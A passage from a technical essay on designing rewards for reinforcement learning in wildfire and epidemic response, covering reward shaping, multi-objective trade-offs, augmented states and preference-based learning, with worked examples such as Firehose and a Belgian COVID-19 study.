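$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(M_t - M_{t-1}).$$

Every score between the first and the last appears twice in this sum, once multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and once by $-\gamma^t$. Collecting the pairs gives

$$G = \gamma^{T-1}M_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}M_t - M_0.$$

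The weights on the intermediate scores add up to $1-\gamma^{T-1}$, so the same return can be written as

$$G = \gamma^{T-1}M_T + (1-\gamma^{T-1})\,\bar{M} - M_0,$$

where $\bar{M}$ is an average of the score during the episode, with more weight on earlier steps. The policy cannot change the starting score $M_0$. In a full 24-hour episode of 144 steps, the final score has a weight of 0.24 and the average has a weight of 0.76. In an episode that ends after six hours, the weights are 0.70 and 0.30.

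For long fires, training therefore mostly rewards keeping the score high during the day, although the published comparison uses only the final score. A designer whose user cares only about the final damage can set the discount factor to 1, which removes the average. This is mathematically safe here because every episode ends within 144 steps, but it can make learning less stable. If the user values delay, the designer can instead add a reward for each hour before an escape and ask the user how large it should be.

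### Weights, boundaries and distances

One way to write place into a reward is to use a weight map, which gives each cell its own penalty for burning. A cell of town might carry 20 times the penalty of a cell of scrub. Every cell saved then improves the total reward, even after the fire has entered the town.

A single penalty for entry is the same however much of the zone burns. Plans F and P both let fire into the zone, so both incur the full penalty, even though P saves an extra 2.5 square km. Once the fire crosses the boundary, the penalty provides no incentive to protect what remains. This suits an explosives store, where any fire could be a disaster, better than it suits a town. A designer can also combine the two approaches, with one penalty for entry and another for each cell lost.

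The designer must also decide where to draw the boundary. *HIVEX* uses a 150-unit radius, which gives a circle about 5% of the island's area. A wider circle would leave more room for error but would also penalise fires that were going to stop well short of the village.

A distance term changes gradually as the fire approaches, so a policy gets a signal before anything valuable burns. Khoshdel, Luo and Afghah (2024), in *PyroTrack*, used one for a simulated drone that follows the edge of a fire but doesn't fight it. Part of the drone's reward is

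$$10\,e^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the fire. If $d$ counts grid cells, this is worth 10 points at the fire, 3.7 points one cell away and 0.5 points three cells away, so nearly all the incentive lies within a few cells. Flying over a burning cell costs 200 points, which is as much as the distance term can earn in 20 steps.

A designer could use a similar curve as a penalty for fire near a town, and would have to choose how quickly it fades. But a fire that crews hold for ten hours at a line 500 metres from the town accumulates a large penalty without harming anyone there. The policy could reduce that penalty by steering the fire towards land farther away, including land the user would rather keep.

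Khoshdel and colleagues also suggest adjusting the weights during a mission as priorities change. In a wildfire, the weight on a town might reasonably fall once everyone has left. The state would then need to include whether the evacuation is complete, because otherwise the policy's input would not indicate which weights applied.

### Firehose and the protected letters

In *Firehose*, a student project at MIT in spring 2022, Shen and Curtis trained policies on a reward that includes a map of protected places. They used Cell2Fire, a simulator that draws on the Canadian system for predicting fire behaviour. At each step, the policy chooses one cell of the grid to "harvest", which puts out any fire there and prevents the cell from burning later. On a 20-by-20 grid, the policy has 400 possible actions. The fire can spread to several cells in the time it takes to harvest one, so putting out flames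 one by one may not be enough.

Their basic reward is

$$R = -10\,\frac{\text{cells on fire}}{\text{all cells}}.$$

On the 20 by 20 grid, each burning cell subtracts 0.025 points per step. Ignoring discounting, 40 cells burning for 5 steps lose 5 points, and so do 10 cells burning for 20 steps. The formula combines duration and extent at a fixed rate, so a user who cares more about speed cannot weight it separately. Because the formula penalises a cell for as long as it burns, slow-burning forest would lose more points than grass that burns out quickly, even if the user valued the two equally.

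To protect particular places, Shen and Curtis split this reward using a map $M$ that marks protected cells with 1 and all others with 0:

$$R_{\text{priority}} = \alpha\,R \odot M + (1-\alpha)\,R \odot (1-M).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes cell-by-cell multiplication. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a protected cell counts relative to any other cell. This ratio is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which equals 1 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9, and 99 when it is 0.99. A user who values a square km of town as much as 20 square km of scrub would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.95.

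Shen and Curtis set $\alpha$ to 1 to exaggerate the effect. At that setting, land outside the zone has no value in the reward, so the policy gains nothing by putting out a fire that never threatens the zone, and all the surrounding forest can burn without penalty. Even a user who puts the zone first would probably prefer 0.99, which still rewards the policy for saving other land when the zone is safe.

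For the experiment, they drew the letters "MIT" on the map as protected zones. The trained policy built walls of harvested cells around the zones, whether the fire always started in the same place or its starting point varied. The researchers describe this result as purely qualitative. They provide pictures and videos but don't count how many protected cells burned or how much other land the policy gave up.

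The walls are reasonable evidence that a policy can learn to follow a map of priorities. They provide little evidence about conflicts between goals, because at $\alpha = 1$ the reward contains only one goal. A more informative experiment would train policies at several values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 and measure the losses inside and outside the zone for each.

Shen and Curtis also tried to speed up learning by adding a penalty for harvesting a cell more than two units from the nearest flame. They then compared policies trained with and without this penalty, along with random choices and two hand-written rules, from 1,000 random starting points on the 20 by 20 grid. All the scores below use the basic cells-on-fire reward, which excludes the distance penalty.

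| How the next cell is chosen | Mean score, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| At random | −82.2 ± 3.8 |
| Policy trained on the basic reward | −36.7 ± 3.1 |
| Policy trained with the distance penalty | −34.7 ± 2.8 |
| Burning cell nearest the starting point | −22.8 ± 2.5 |
| Burning cell farthest from the starting point | −20.4 ± 2.6 |

The distance penalty barely helped, and the intervals for the two trained policies overlap. Both hand-written rules, though simple enough to state in one sentence each, did much better on average.

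Longer training narrowed the gap. After 20 million steps, four times the usual amount, a policy trained on the basic reward nearly matched the rules on average. It scored best at 46.8% of the starting points, compared with 36% for the farthest-cell rule and 16.4% for the nearest-cell rule. Shen and Curtis explain that when the policy failed to contain a fire, it scored much worse, which lowered its average. A fire service that mainly wants to avoid disasters might still choose one of the rules.

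The distance penalty also conflicts with the behaviour that the priority map produced. To build a wall around a town before the fire arrives, a policy has to harvest cells far from any flame. On the 20 by 20 grid, harvesting a cell 12 units from the nearest flame would add a penalty of about 0.07 points, as much as three burning cells add in one step. Shen and Curtis tested the distance penalty and the priority map separately, so this conflict did not arise in their results, but it would if a designer combined them.

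### Separating learning aids from goals

The distance penalty is a *shaping reward*, an extra term that a designer adds to speed up learning, not because the user values what it measures. Designers are tempted to add such terms when the real reward comes late. A policy that starts by acting at random may go through thousands of fires before it happens to save a town, and a small reward for each step in the right direction gives it earlier feedback.

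In a well-known 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a simpler task. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100, but the designer adds 3 points for every move forward, so a move forward earns 2 points overall and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point each time, and without a time limit, repeating this eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

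Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer first chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising each state $s$ is. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem states that adding a shaping reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved a converse, that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without more knowledge of the task.

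The reason becomes clear when the shaping rewards are added up over an episode. Each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in the final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on how the fire started, not on the policy's actions, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Klassen points out that the result therefore also holds for suboptimal policies, which is useful because trained policies are usually suboptimal. In the bicycle task, if the potential increases by 3 with each position, a move back loses an extra 3 points, so going back and forth no longer gains points.

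The potential must be zero in the final state, a condition that is easy to forget. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a nonzero final potential biases the return and can change the best policy. Suppose a designer gives an aircraft a potential of 2 points while it carries water. Filling the tank adds about 2 points to the reward, and emptying it subtracts 2. If the episode ends with the tank full, the last step must also subtract 2 points, or the policy would have a reason to finish with water it should have dropped.

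*HIVEX* awards 100 points for steering an aeroplane towards the water around the island, ten times as much as for the fire being out. Being near water has no value in itself, so this term is a learning aid, yet it carries the largest reward. *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* similarly mixes penalties for fire growth, which a user would care about, with a penalty for hovering over burnt or inert ground, which matters only because it wastes time.

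A designer can usually tell goals from aids by asking whether the user would give anything up for the term. A county might accept losing some land to end a fire four hours sooner, so time can be a goal, but it would not give up a house to keep a helicopter from hovering, so a term that discourages hovering is an aid. The same term can be a goal in one task and an aid in another. Being close to the fire is part of the monitoring drone's job in *PyroTrack*, whereas in Firehose it was only a hint about where to act.

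Goals should change which policy is best, so they belong in the reward at a weight the user has agreed to. Terms that only help the policy learn should be potential-based. This form can fix the penalty for fire near a town. If the potential rises with the distance between the fire and the town, the policy loses points when the fire approaches and regains them when it retreats. These changes cancel by the end of the episode, so they give the policy early feedback without altering the user's trade-off between hours and land.

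Some learning algorithms store an estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping with a potential has the same effect on these algorithms as adding the potential to their starting estimates. The shaping acts as a first guess, which later experience can correct.

The best first guess for a state's potential would be the return that the best policy can still earn from that state. Klassen describes a grid task in which each step costs 1 point and each attempted move makes about 0.8 of a step of progress, so the potential is minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. For a wildfire, the designer could use a fast, rough forecast of the damage still to come. A poor forecast might slow training, but it would not change which policy is best.

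The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical result assumes a fixed potential, while many newer methods change the extra reward during training. He finds that existing theory gives limited guidance on how these changing rewards interact with neural networks and other parts of modern training. Even a fixed potential can lead a short training run to a better or worse policy than it would have found without one. Designers therefore need to train policies with and without the extra reward and compare them on the original reward, as Shen and Curtis did with their distance penalty.

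## Combining goals that conflict

Most of the rewards described so far add the goals together. This lets the designer score each step separately, but it rules out some reasonable choices, as a third plan for the invented fire shows.

| | Hours to containment | Protected zone lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan F (fast) | 6 | 3 square km |
| Plan C (compromise) | 8 | 2 square km |
| Plan P (protective) | 10 | 0.5 square km |

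Plan C loses less land than F and takes less time than P, so neither dominates it. All three plans lie on the Pareto front, and a user who wants some speed and some protection could sensibly choose C.

With the same penalties as before, 1 point per hour and $w$ points per square km, plan C's total penalty is $8 + 2w$. This is lower than F's only if $w$ is above 2, and lower than P's only if $w$ is below about 1.33, so no weight makes C the best of the three. At $w = 1.6$, where F and P tie, each has a penalty of 10.8 points and C has a penalty of 11.2.

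Going from F to C takes two extra hours and saves 1 square km. Going from C to P takes another two hours and saves 1.5 square km. Anyone who trades hours for land at a fixed rate and accepts the first exchange will therefore accept the second, which saves more land for the same time. A user who stops at C has no fixed rate, perhaps because the town could cope with losing 2 square km but not 3.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the same gap with a mining company that can dig for one mineral, for another, or for some of each at a poorer site. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two clients happy, but no prices for the minerals would make it the best choice. The *convex hull* is the survey's term for the policies that are best under some set of weights. A designer who trained a hundred fire policies,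 each with different weights, would get F or P every time and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

### Five rules and the plans they select

In the table below, $T$ is the hours to containment and $L$ is the square km of protected zone lost. Each rule picks the plan with the lowest value of its formula.

| Rule | Formula | Plan selected | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $T + wL$ | F if $w$ is below 1.6, P if above | Flooded farmland, where crops and pumping both have a price |
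| Threshold | $T + k\max(0, L-2)^3$ | F if $k$ is below 2, C if above | Floodwater that does little harm until it reaches doorsteps |
| Strict ranking | $L$ first, then $T$ to break ties | P | Rescue from a collapsed building, where the number still trapped comes first |
| Hard constraint | $T$, among plans with $L \le 2$ | C | An epidemic with a fixed number of hospital beds |
| Non-linear utility, here squared loss | $T + kL^2$ | F if $k$ is below 0.4, C from 0.4 to 0.53, P if above | A fire where each further loss is harder to absorb than the last |

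A *weighted sum* is suitable when the user would trade one loss for another at a fixed rate, however much has already burned. It is also the easiest rule to train with, because any ordinary algorithm can use the weighted reward at each step.

A *threshold* charges nothing until a loss passes some level. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, use one for a simulated scavenger that collects resources and takes damage from enemies. Its utility is

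$$R - \max\big(0, (D-2)^3\big),$$

where $R$ is the number of resources collected and $D$ is the damage. The table adapts this formula to the fire. Cubing makes a small excess cheap and a large one very expensive, since 1 square km over the threshold adds $k$ points and 3 square km over adds $27k$. It also makes the formula sensitive to units. In hectares, plan F's excess is 100 instead of 1, and its cube is a million, so the designer would have to shrink $k$ by the same factor.

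A *strict ranking*, also called lexicographic, compares plans on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. It selects P if land comes first and F if time comes first. When the first goal is a continuous quantity, exact ties are rare, so the second goal seldom matters. With land first, a plan that lost 0.49 square km and took 40 hours would beat P, a result hardly any user would want. The rule works better when the first goal is a small whole number, such as the number of people still trapped, because many plans then tie and the second goal can decide between them. FEMA's list of priorities looks like a strict ranking, though the wildfire agencies accept some risk to crews to protect property. A designer can allow for that by treating all risks below an agreed level as equal.

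A formula can also break the intended ranking of goals by accident. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve research ideas, credits lexicographic reinforcement learning to Gábor and colleagues (1998) and calls its own reward lexicographic. The reward has five primary criteria and four secondary ones. An idea that meets all five primary criteria and none of the secondary ones scores 5, but an idea that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7.

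Under a *hard constraint*, as Roijers and colleagues define it, any policy that breaks a cap is worse than any policy that keeps it, regardless of the other goals. "The fastest plan that loses at most 2 square km" selects C, and so does any cap from 2 up to just under 3. A cap gives no credit for staying well below the limit. It also doesn't determine which plan to choose when every available plan exceeds the limit, so the designer has to add a fallback, such as choosing the plan with the smallest excess.

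Hospital capacity is a natural limit to set on infections. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) set out to minimise economic harm without overwhelming hospitals. However, according to Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, Kompella's team combined their objectives in a weighted sum with hand-tuned weights. Such a sum penalises exceeding hospital capacity but still allows it if the economic benefit is large enough.

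*Non-linear utility* covers every rule in which the value of a further hour or hectare depends on how much has already gone. Thresholds and caps are examples, and so is the squared loss in the table. Another is the Tchebycheff function, which compares each plan with an ideal that combines the best result on every goal. Here the ideal is 6 hours and 0.5 square km, and the cost of a plan is its largest weighted shortfall:

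$$\max\big(T - 6,\; v(L - 0.5)\big).$$

With $v = 1.6$, plans F and P each have a loss of 4 and plan C has a loss of 2.4. C is the best choice for any $v$ between 0.8 and about 2.7, a much wider range than under the squared loss. The full version adds a very small weighted sum to separate plans with equal shortfalls. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof that every policy on the Pareto front is best under this function for some choice of weights. The function suits a user who mainly wants to avoid doing badly on any one goal.

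Non-linear rules can also help divide a service fairly. In a small example from Peng and colleagues, a taxi has time to give three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. No weighted sum of the two ride counts ranks one ride in each highest, but their product does, because it is zero for the other two options. An ambulance service that covers two districts could use the same rule, or score itself on the worse-served district.

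### Average outcomes and single incidents

Plans F, C and P each have one fixed result, but a real policy does better in some fires than in others. The user therefore has to decide whether to apply the utility function to the average result or to each fire separately. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns from one fire, $u$ is the utility function and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many fires, the two options are

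$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

Researchers call the first *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. The two are equal for a weighted sum but differ for most other rules, sometimes by a lot.

Suppose a policy loses nothing in 19 fires and 10 square km of protected zone in the twentieth. Its average loss is 0.5 square km, the same as plan P's, so it easily meets a cap of 2 square km on the average. If the cap applies to each fire instead, the policy exceeds it by 8 square km in the twentieth. Squaring the losses before averaging also gives a much larger penalty than squaring the average. The square of the average loss is 0.25, but the average of the squared losses is 5, or 20 times as much.

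The distinction also affects whether plan C is worth choosing. A policy that randomly uses plan F in 60% of fires and plan P in the other 40% takes 7.6 hours and loses 2 square km on average, so it beats C on time and equals it on land. C is undominated only if the user compares single plans. Roijers and colleagues show that if random choices are acceptable and only averages matter, mixing policies from the convex hull can match or beat any other policy. But the random policy loses 3 square km in most fires, while C never loses more than 2.

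Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon make the same point in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* with a delivery company that has two large clients. Tossing a coin each day to decide which client to serve is fair over a year, but on any given day one client gets nothing and may cancel the contract. Randomness can also be unacceptable in itself. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir policy that has some chance of opening the gates and draining the lake onto a nearby town. They would exclude such a policy however good its other outcomes were.

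They recommend judging a policy by its average results when the user will run it many times and cares about the overall result, and by the utility of each incident when a single run matters. An agency that budgets its flying hours by the season can reasonably use the average for flying costs. But if a town loses 10 square km to one fire, the fact that 19 other fires caused no loss doesn't reduce the damage to that town. The same service may therefore need an average for money and a per-incident rule for protected land.

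In a simulator with random wind, few policies are certain to stay within a cap, so the user has to specify how often a breach is tolerable. The policy with one disaster in twenty fires would satisfy the rule "at most 2 square km in 95% of fires". The rule also treats a loss of 10 square km the same as a loss of 2.1, so it needs a second term for the size of the breach.

### Keeping count during the incident

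A per-incident rule makes training harder because the designer can no longer score each step in isolation. A policy that loses 0.1 square km in each of 24 steps loses 2.4 in total, which exceeds the cap of 2. The best order to give can also depend on the running total. When 1.9 square km have already burned, another small loss could exceed the cap, whereas after a loss of 0.3 the policy can send aircraft elsewhere. The policy's input therefore has to include the running totals. Researchers call a state with these totals added an *augmented state*.

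Peng and colleagues proved that the best policy needs only the current state, the time left and the running total for each objective. Their algorithm rounds the totals to a grid of values. It starts at the last step, where the utility of each set of totals is known, and works backwards to find the best action for each state and set of totals. With 100 steps and totals in whole numbers, two objectives give about 10,000 combinations of totals to check in each state, and five give about 10 billion. Their guarantee of a near-best policy also requires a smooth utility function. A hard cap of 2 square km on losses is not smooth, because a loss of 1.99 square km passes and 2.01 fails.

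The tests used small grids with deterministic transitions. In the scavenger task with the threshold penalty, the algorithm scored 3.4 on average, while the best of four alternatives scored 1.4. But when a taxi served two queues and its score was the lower of the two totals, the algorithm averaged 3.0, below the average of about 4.1 for a simpler method that alternated between two policies.

A policy with a non-linear utility generally needs someone to keep measuring the rewards during real incidents, even if it has stopped learning, because its input includes the running totals. An ordinary policy needs rewards only during training and can then act on the state alone. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes this practical difference and says earlier research had overlooked it.

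In one example, a policy earns points towards two goals, and the utility is the lower of the two totals. The first step gives 4 points to one of the goals at random, and in the second step the policy chooses which goal gets another 4. If the policy can observe the totals, it always chooses the goal with zero, so both goals end on 4 and the utility is 4. Without that information, it picks the wrong goal half the time, which leaves the other on zero, so its average utility is 2.

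A wildfire policy with a cap on how much protected land may burn needs a live estimate of how much has already burned. A simulator provides that figure directly. At a real fire, it may have to come from aircraft observations made through smoke, and the policy would lose part of its input if the sensor failed. Vamplew and Foale list some exceptions to this requirement, including tasks with no randomness and tasks in which rewards arrive only at the end.

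Where nobody can measure the rewards, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict them from the state and action. Adding this model to a policy that is already trained can go wrong. In the example, it would predict 2 points for each goal after the first step, which is the average but never happens. The policy was never trained on those totals, so its choice would still be a guess. Vamplew and Foale then add a safe first action that leads to 3 points for each goal. A policy trained from the start with predicted rewards would learn to take it and get a utility of 3. They give worked examples and no experiments, but the logic is simple enough that the examples are convincing.

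### Whether a single reward is enough

Some researchers think separate objectives are unnecessary. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Sutton and Doina Precup claimed more broadly that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence in general. They accepted that goals can conflict, but argued that one reward can represent weighted combinations, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also considered single-reward problems the general case, so a method that solves them would also solve multi-objective problems.

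Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disagree on each point. They argue that weighted combinations miss solutions like plan C, and that no single number can represent some preferences, including a strict ranking. A system that has learned from only one number also has little information to help it adapt when its goals change. They also argue that methods for reward vectors are the more general ones, since a single reward is just a vector with one entry.

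Supporters of a single reward have a better answer to plan C than the debate suggests. A designer can put the running totals in the state, give no reward until the fire is over, and then give one reward equal to the utility of the whole incident. For the cap, that reward could be minus the hours taken if the zone lost at most 2 square km, and −1,000 otherwise. Plan C then scores −8, plan P −10 and plan F −1,000. This works for any per-incident utility that is a number, and Peng and colleagues' method relies on the same idea. But the larger state and late reward make learning slow, and Roijers and colleagues warn that the larger state can make the problem too big to solve.

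A strict ranking, in which preventing deaths always comes before saving time, is harder to imitate with weighted penalties. If the designer subtracts 1 point per hour and 1,000 points per death, the policy will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death to save slightly more than an hour. A larger penalty for deaths reduces the risk the policy will accept, but never to zero. This may not matter much to a fire service, since no service grounds every aircraft to avoid a tiny risk.

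A single reward may also fail to capture a utility based on averages. Suppose plan A protects the eastern district, plan B protects the western one, and the user wants both districts to fare equally well over a season. Choosing between A and B at random would achieve that. But under any single reward, the random choice earns an average of what A and B earn, so it can never score higher than both, and training won't favor it.

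*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines what different ways of writing an objective can express. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes an axiomatic framework for strictly ranked goals.

For emergency response, the stronger argument for separate objectives is that users should see the trade-offs before the designer fixes them, as discussed in the first section. Separate objectives also make mistakes easier to find, as Hayes and colleagues point out. If a policy leaves a ridge undefended, a single score might show only that defending it would have lowered the total by 3 points. Separate scores could show that defending it would have saved forest but put an aircrew at greater risk. The user can then judge whether that risk was estimated wrongly or weighted wrongly.

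### Learning the policies before choosing between them

If the user's priorities are unknown or likely to change, the designer can train a set of policies and let the user choose after seeing their results. Hayes and colleagues recommend first collecting whatever the user already knows about the trade-offs and asking whether random choices are acceptable. If the utility is a weighted sum or the user accepts random mixing of policies, the designer only needs the policies on the convex hull. Otherwise the designer needs the whole Pareto front, which can be far larger and take more computation to find.

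The obvious method is to train one policy for each of many weights. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) does this for COVID-19, with the highest weight about 3,000 times the lowest. The resulting policies strike different balances between infections and economic cost. Simple rules based on case counts came close to some of these policies, so a comparison with simple rules is worthwhile here, as it was for Firehose.

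A method that needs less computation trains a single network that takes the weights as an extra input. For each simulated incident, the designer draws random weights, gives them to the network along with the state, and uses them to score the result. After enough incidents, the network can act on any weights the user enters without retraining, so a fire service could put more weight on protecting a town when the wind changes. Deschamps and colleagues note that these networks can recover only policies that some weighted sum selects, although some of the papers describing them claim that they recover the whole Pareto front. Because no weighted sum selects plan C, such a network would never offer it.

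Seeing the results can also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a city that trains traffic policies to reduce pollution, then finds on a map that levels are high around a school. They suggest splitting the objective into one measure for the whole city and another for sensitive places, then training again. A fire service that found its policies sacrificing the same campsite every time could also split its objective and retrain.

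### Belgium's way out of lockdown

Reymond and colleagues applied this approach to the first wave of COVID-19 in Belgium. They used an epidemic model that had informed Belgian policymakers in 2020, with ten age groups and separate stages for infection, hospital care, intensive care and death. The simulation starts on 1 March 2020 and imposes the real lockdown from 14 March. From 4 May until the end of August, the learned policy sets the share of normal contacts allowed each week at work, at school and in leisure. Schools stay closed during the summer holidays regardless of the policy's output.

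The reward vector has two entries. The first is minus the number of new hospital admissions, or new infections in some runs. The second is minus the number of social contacts that uninfected people miss because of the restrictions, which is used to represent the burden on society. This measure counts a missed school contact the same as a missed contact in a bar, so a government that cared more about schools would want to count the two separately.

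They trained a Pareto Conditioned Network, a single network that takes a desired outcome as input instead of weights. It works as follows:

1. The program runs simulated epidemics and records the state, the action and the reward vector for every week.
2. When an epidemic ends, the program goes back over each week and notes how many weeks remained and what total rewards followed.
3. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the weeks remaining and the rewards that followed. In effect, it learns which action led to which result.
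4. The program runs more epidemics with the updated network, adding random variation to its actions, and keeps the most useful results for the next round of training.
5. After training, the user picks one of the outcomes the program has found. Each week, the program subtracts the rewards received so far from that target and gives the network what is left.

Suppose a government accepts 10,000 more admissions over 17 weeks, and 800 occur in the first week. The network's next input is a target of 9,200 admissions over 16 weeks, along with whatever remains of the target for missed contacts. Because the user specifies an outcome rather than weights, the method can in principle find compromises like plan C.

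The researchers compared the learned policies with 100 policies that kept restrictions constant. The learned policies were better across almost the whole range. In the middle of the range, some avoided over 20,000 more hospital admissions than constant policies with the same number of missed contacts, by relaxing restrictions gradually over the summer. Even the strictest learned policy began easing restrictions in late July, once the simulated epidemic had mostly died out. At the strict end of the range, each person lost more than a thousand social contacts in four months.

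Constant restrictions are a fairly weak baseline, since any sensible government adjusts its rules as cases fall. The experiment also did not compare the method with policies trained on weighted sums, so it doesn't show how many good compromises a weighted sum would have missed. When rerun, the policies came reasonably close to their targets, with an average shortfall equivalent to between about 1,000 and 3,600 extra admissions, depending on whether the simulator included randomness.

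Some policies trained on hospital admissions lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections then grew quickly, but the simulation ended before most of the resulting admissions, so the totals still looked good. Other policies had similar totals without a new wave in August. A minister shown only the two totals could not have told these policies from the ones that lifted restrictions too early. Reymond and colleagues advise experts to examine how a policy behaves before anyone relies on it.

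Because of the weekly subtraction in step 5, this network also needs rewards after deployment. Hospitals can report admissions within days. Counts of missed contacts would have to come from surveys or estimates, and the version trained on infections would need a weekly count that includes people without symptoms.

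## Getting the priorities from the people who hold them

The rules in the previous section need numbers that only the user can supply, such as how many hours of delay one square kilometer of protected zone is worth. Few fire chiefs have that number ready. A designer can ask for it, infer it from the user's choices between outcomes, or read it off a marked map. The user can also steer the training, or describe the goals to a language model that writes the reward. Any of these methods can produce a weight that the user would reject.

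### Asking for the weight outright

Suppose a fire chief says that speed and protected land are equally important. To turn that into weights, the designer has to put hours and square km on a common scale. The choice of scale then determines whether plan F (6 hours, 3 square km lost) or plan P (10 hours, 0.5 square km lost) scores higher.

| How the designer scales the losses | Plan F's total | Plan P's total | Plan selected |
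|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and square km as they stand | 9 | 10.5 | F |
| Each divided by its larger value | 1.6 | 1.17 | P |
| Each rescaled to run from 0 (better plan) to 1 (worse plan) | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The chief's statement is the same in all three rows. Asking for an exchange rate avoids the problem because the question names both units, as in "How many extra hours would you accept to save one square km of this town?" But this question is harder to answer, and the chief might say one hour when asked in the office, then five after seeing which streets the square km contains. A user who would stop at plan C, the compromise from the previous section, has no single rate to give.

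### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most people can say which of two outcomes they prefer without giving either a numerical value. In *preference-based* reinforcement learning, the user watches two recorded clips of simulated incidents and picks the one they prefer. After many choices, a program looks for a reward function that would explain them.

The usual link between picks and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a candidate reward function gives incident A a total of $R_A$ and incident B a total of $R_B$, the probability that the user picks A is

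$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

If two outcomes have equal total rewards, the model gives a 50% chance that a person will choose either one. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring outcome rises to 73% with a one-point lead and 95% with a three-point lead, so the model allows for mistakes and makes them more likely when the totals are close.

Now suppose the reward subtracts 1 point per hour and an unknown $w$ points per square km, and the user picks plan P over plan F. P's lead over F is $2.5w - 4$ points. The model gives the user's pick a probability of 18% if $w$ is 1, 73% if it is 2 and 97% if it is 3. The program picks the $w$ that makes the user's actual answers most probable, so this answer raises the estimate of $w$. If it were the only answer, the estimate would grow without limit.

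Another answer can stop the rise. Suppose the user also picks a 6-hour plan that loses 2 square km over a 10-hour plan that loses 1. That choice has a probability above 1/2 only if $w$ is below 4. The program then estimates $w$ at about 2.6, the value that maximizes the product of the two answers' probabilities.

In a real system, the designer usually replaces the single $w$ with a neural network that assigns a reward to every step. The designer then trains a policy on the fitted reward with standard reinforcement learning.

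The fixed rate is a weakness here too. Suppose the user compares plan C (8 hours, 2 square km) with F and with P, and picks C both times. No weight fits both answers, so the program treats the conflict as noise and estimates a weight of about 1.2. At that weight, the best of the three plans is F, which the user rejected. Asking the same questions again wouldn't help, because the user's answers are consistent but the formula can't represent them.

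### Comparisons with several objectives

A single fitted reward also hides the trade-off from the user, so some recent methods fit a reward vector instead. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, include a set of weights in each question. Whoever answers, called the teacher, picks the better of two segments under those weights. The probability becomes

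$$P(A \succ B \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_A}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_A} + e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_B}},$$

where $\mathbf{R}_A$ holds a separate total for each objective. Questions under many different weights let the program work out the objectives separately. It then trains one policy network that takes the weights as an input. The program keeps collecting comparisons during training and recalculates the rewards of its stored experience as the fit improves.

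Mu and colleagues also prove that, with a perfectly consistent teacher, questions about one objective at a time are enough to find the whole Pareto front, including compromises like plan C. Their proof requires comparing every pair of policies on each objective, which takes 9,900 questions for 100 policies and two objectives.

Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher in their experiments, a program that computes each answer from the task's true reward. They report results comparable to training directly on the true reward on benchmark tasks, and better results than that on two applied tasks, managing energy storage and driving on a motorway.

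A scripted teacher can easily answer a question like "which would you pick if land counted for 0.7 and speed for 0.3?", but a fire chief would have to do arithmetic or guess. The answers also reveal only how to measure speed and land, so the designer still needs another way to get the weights the chief would give them.

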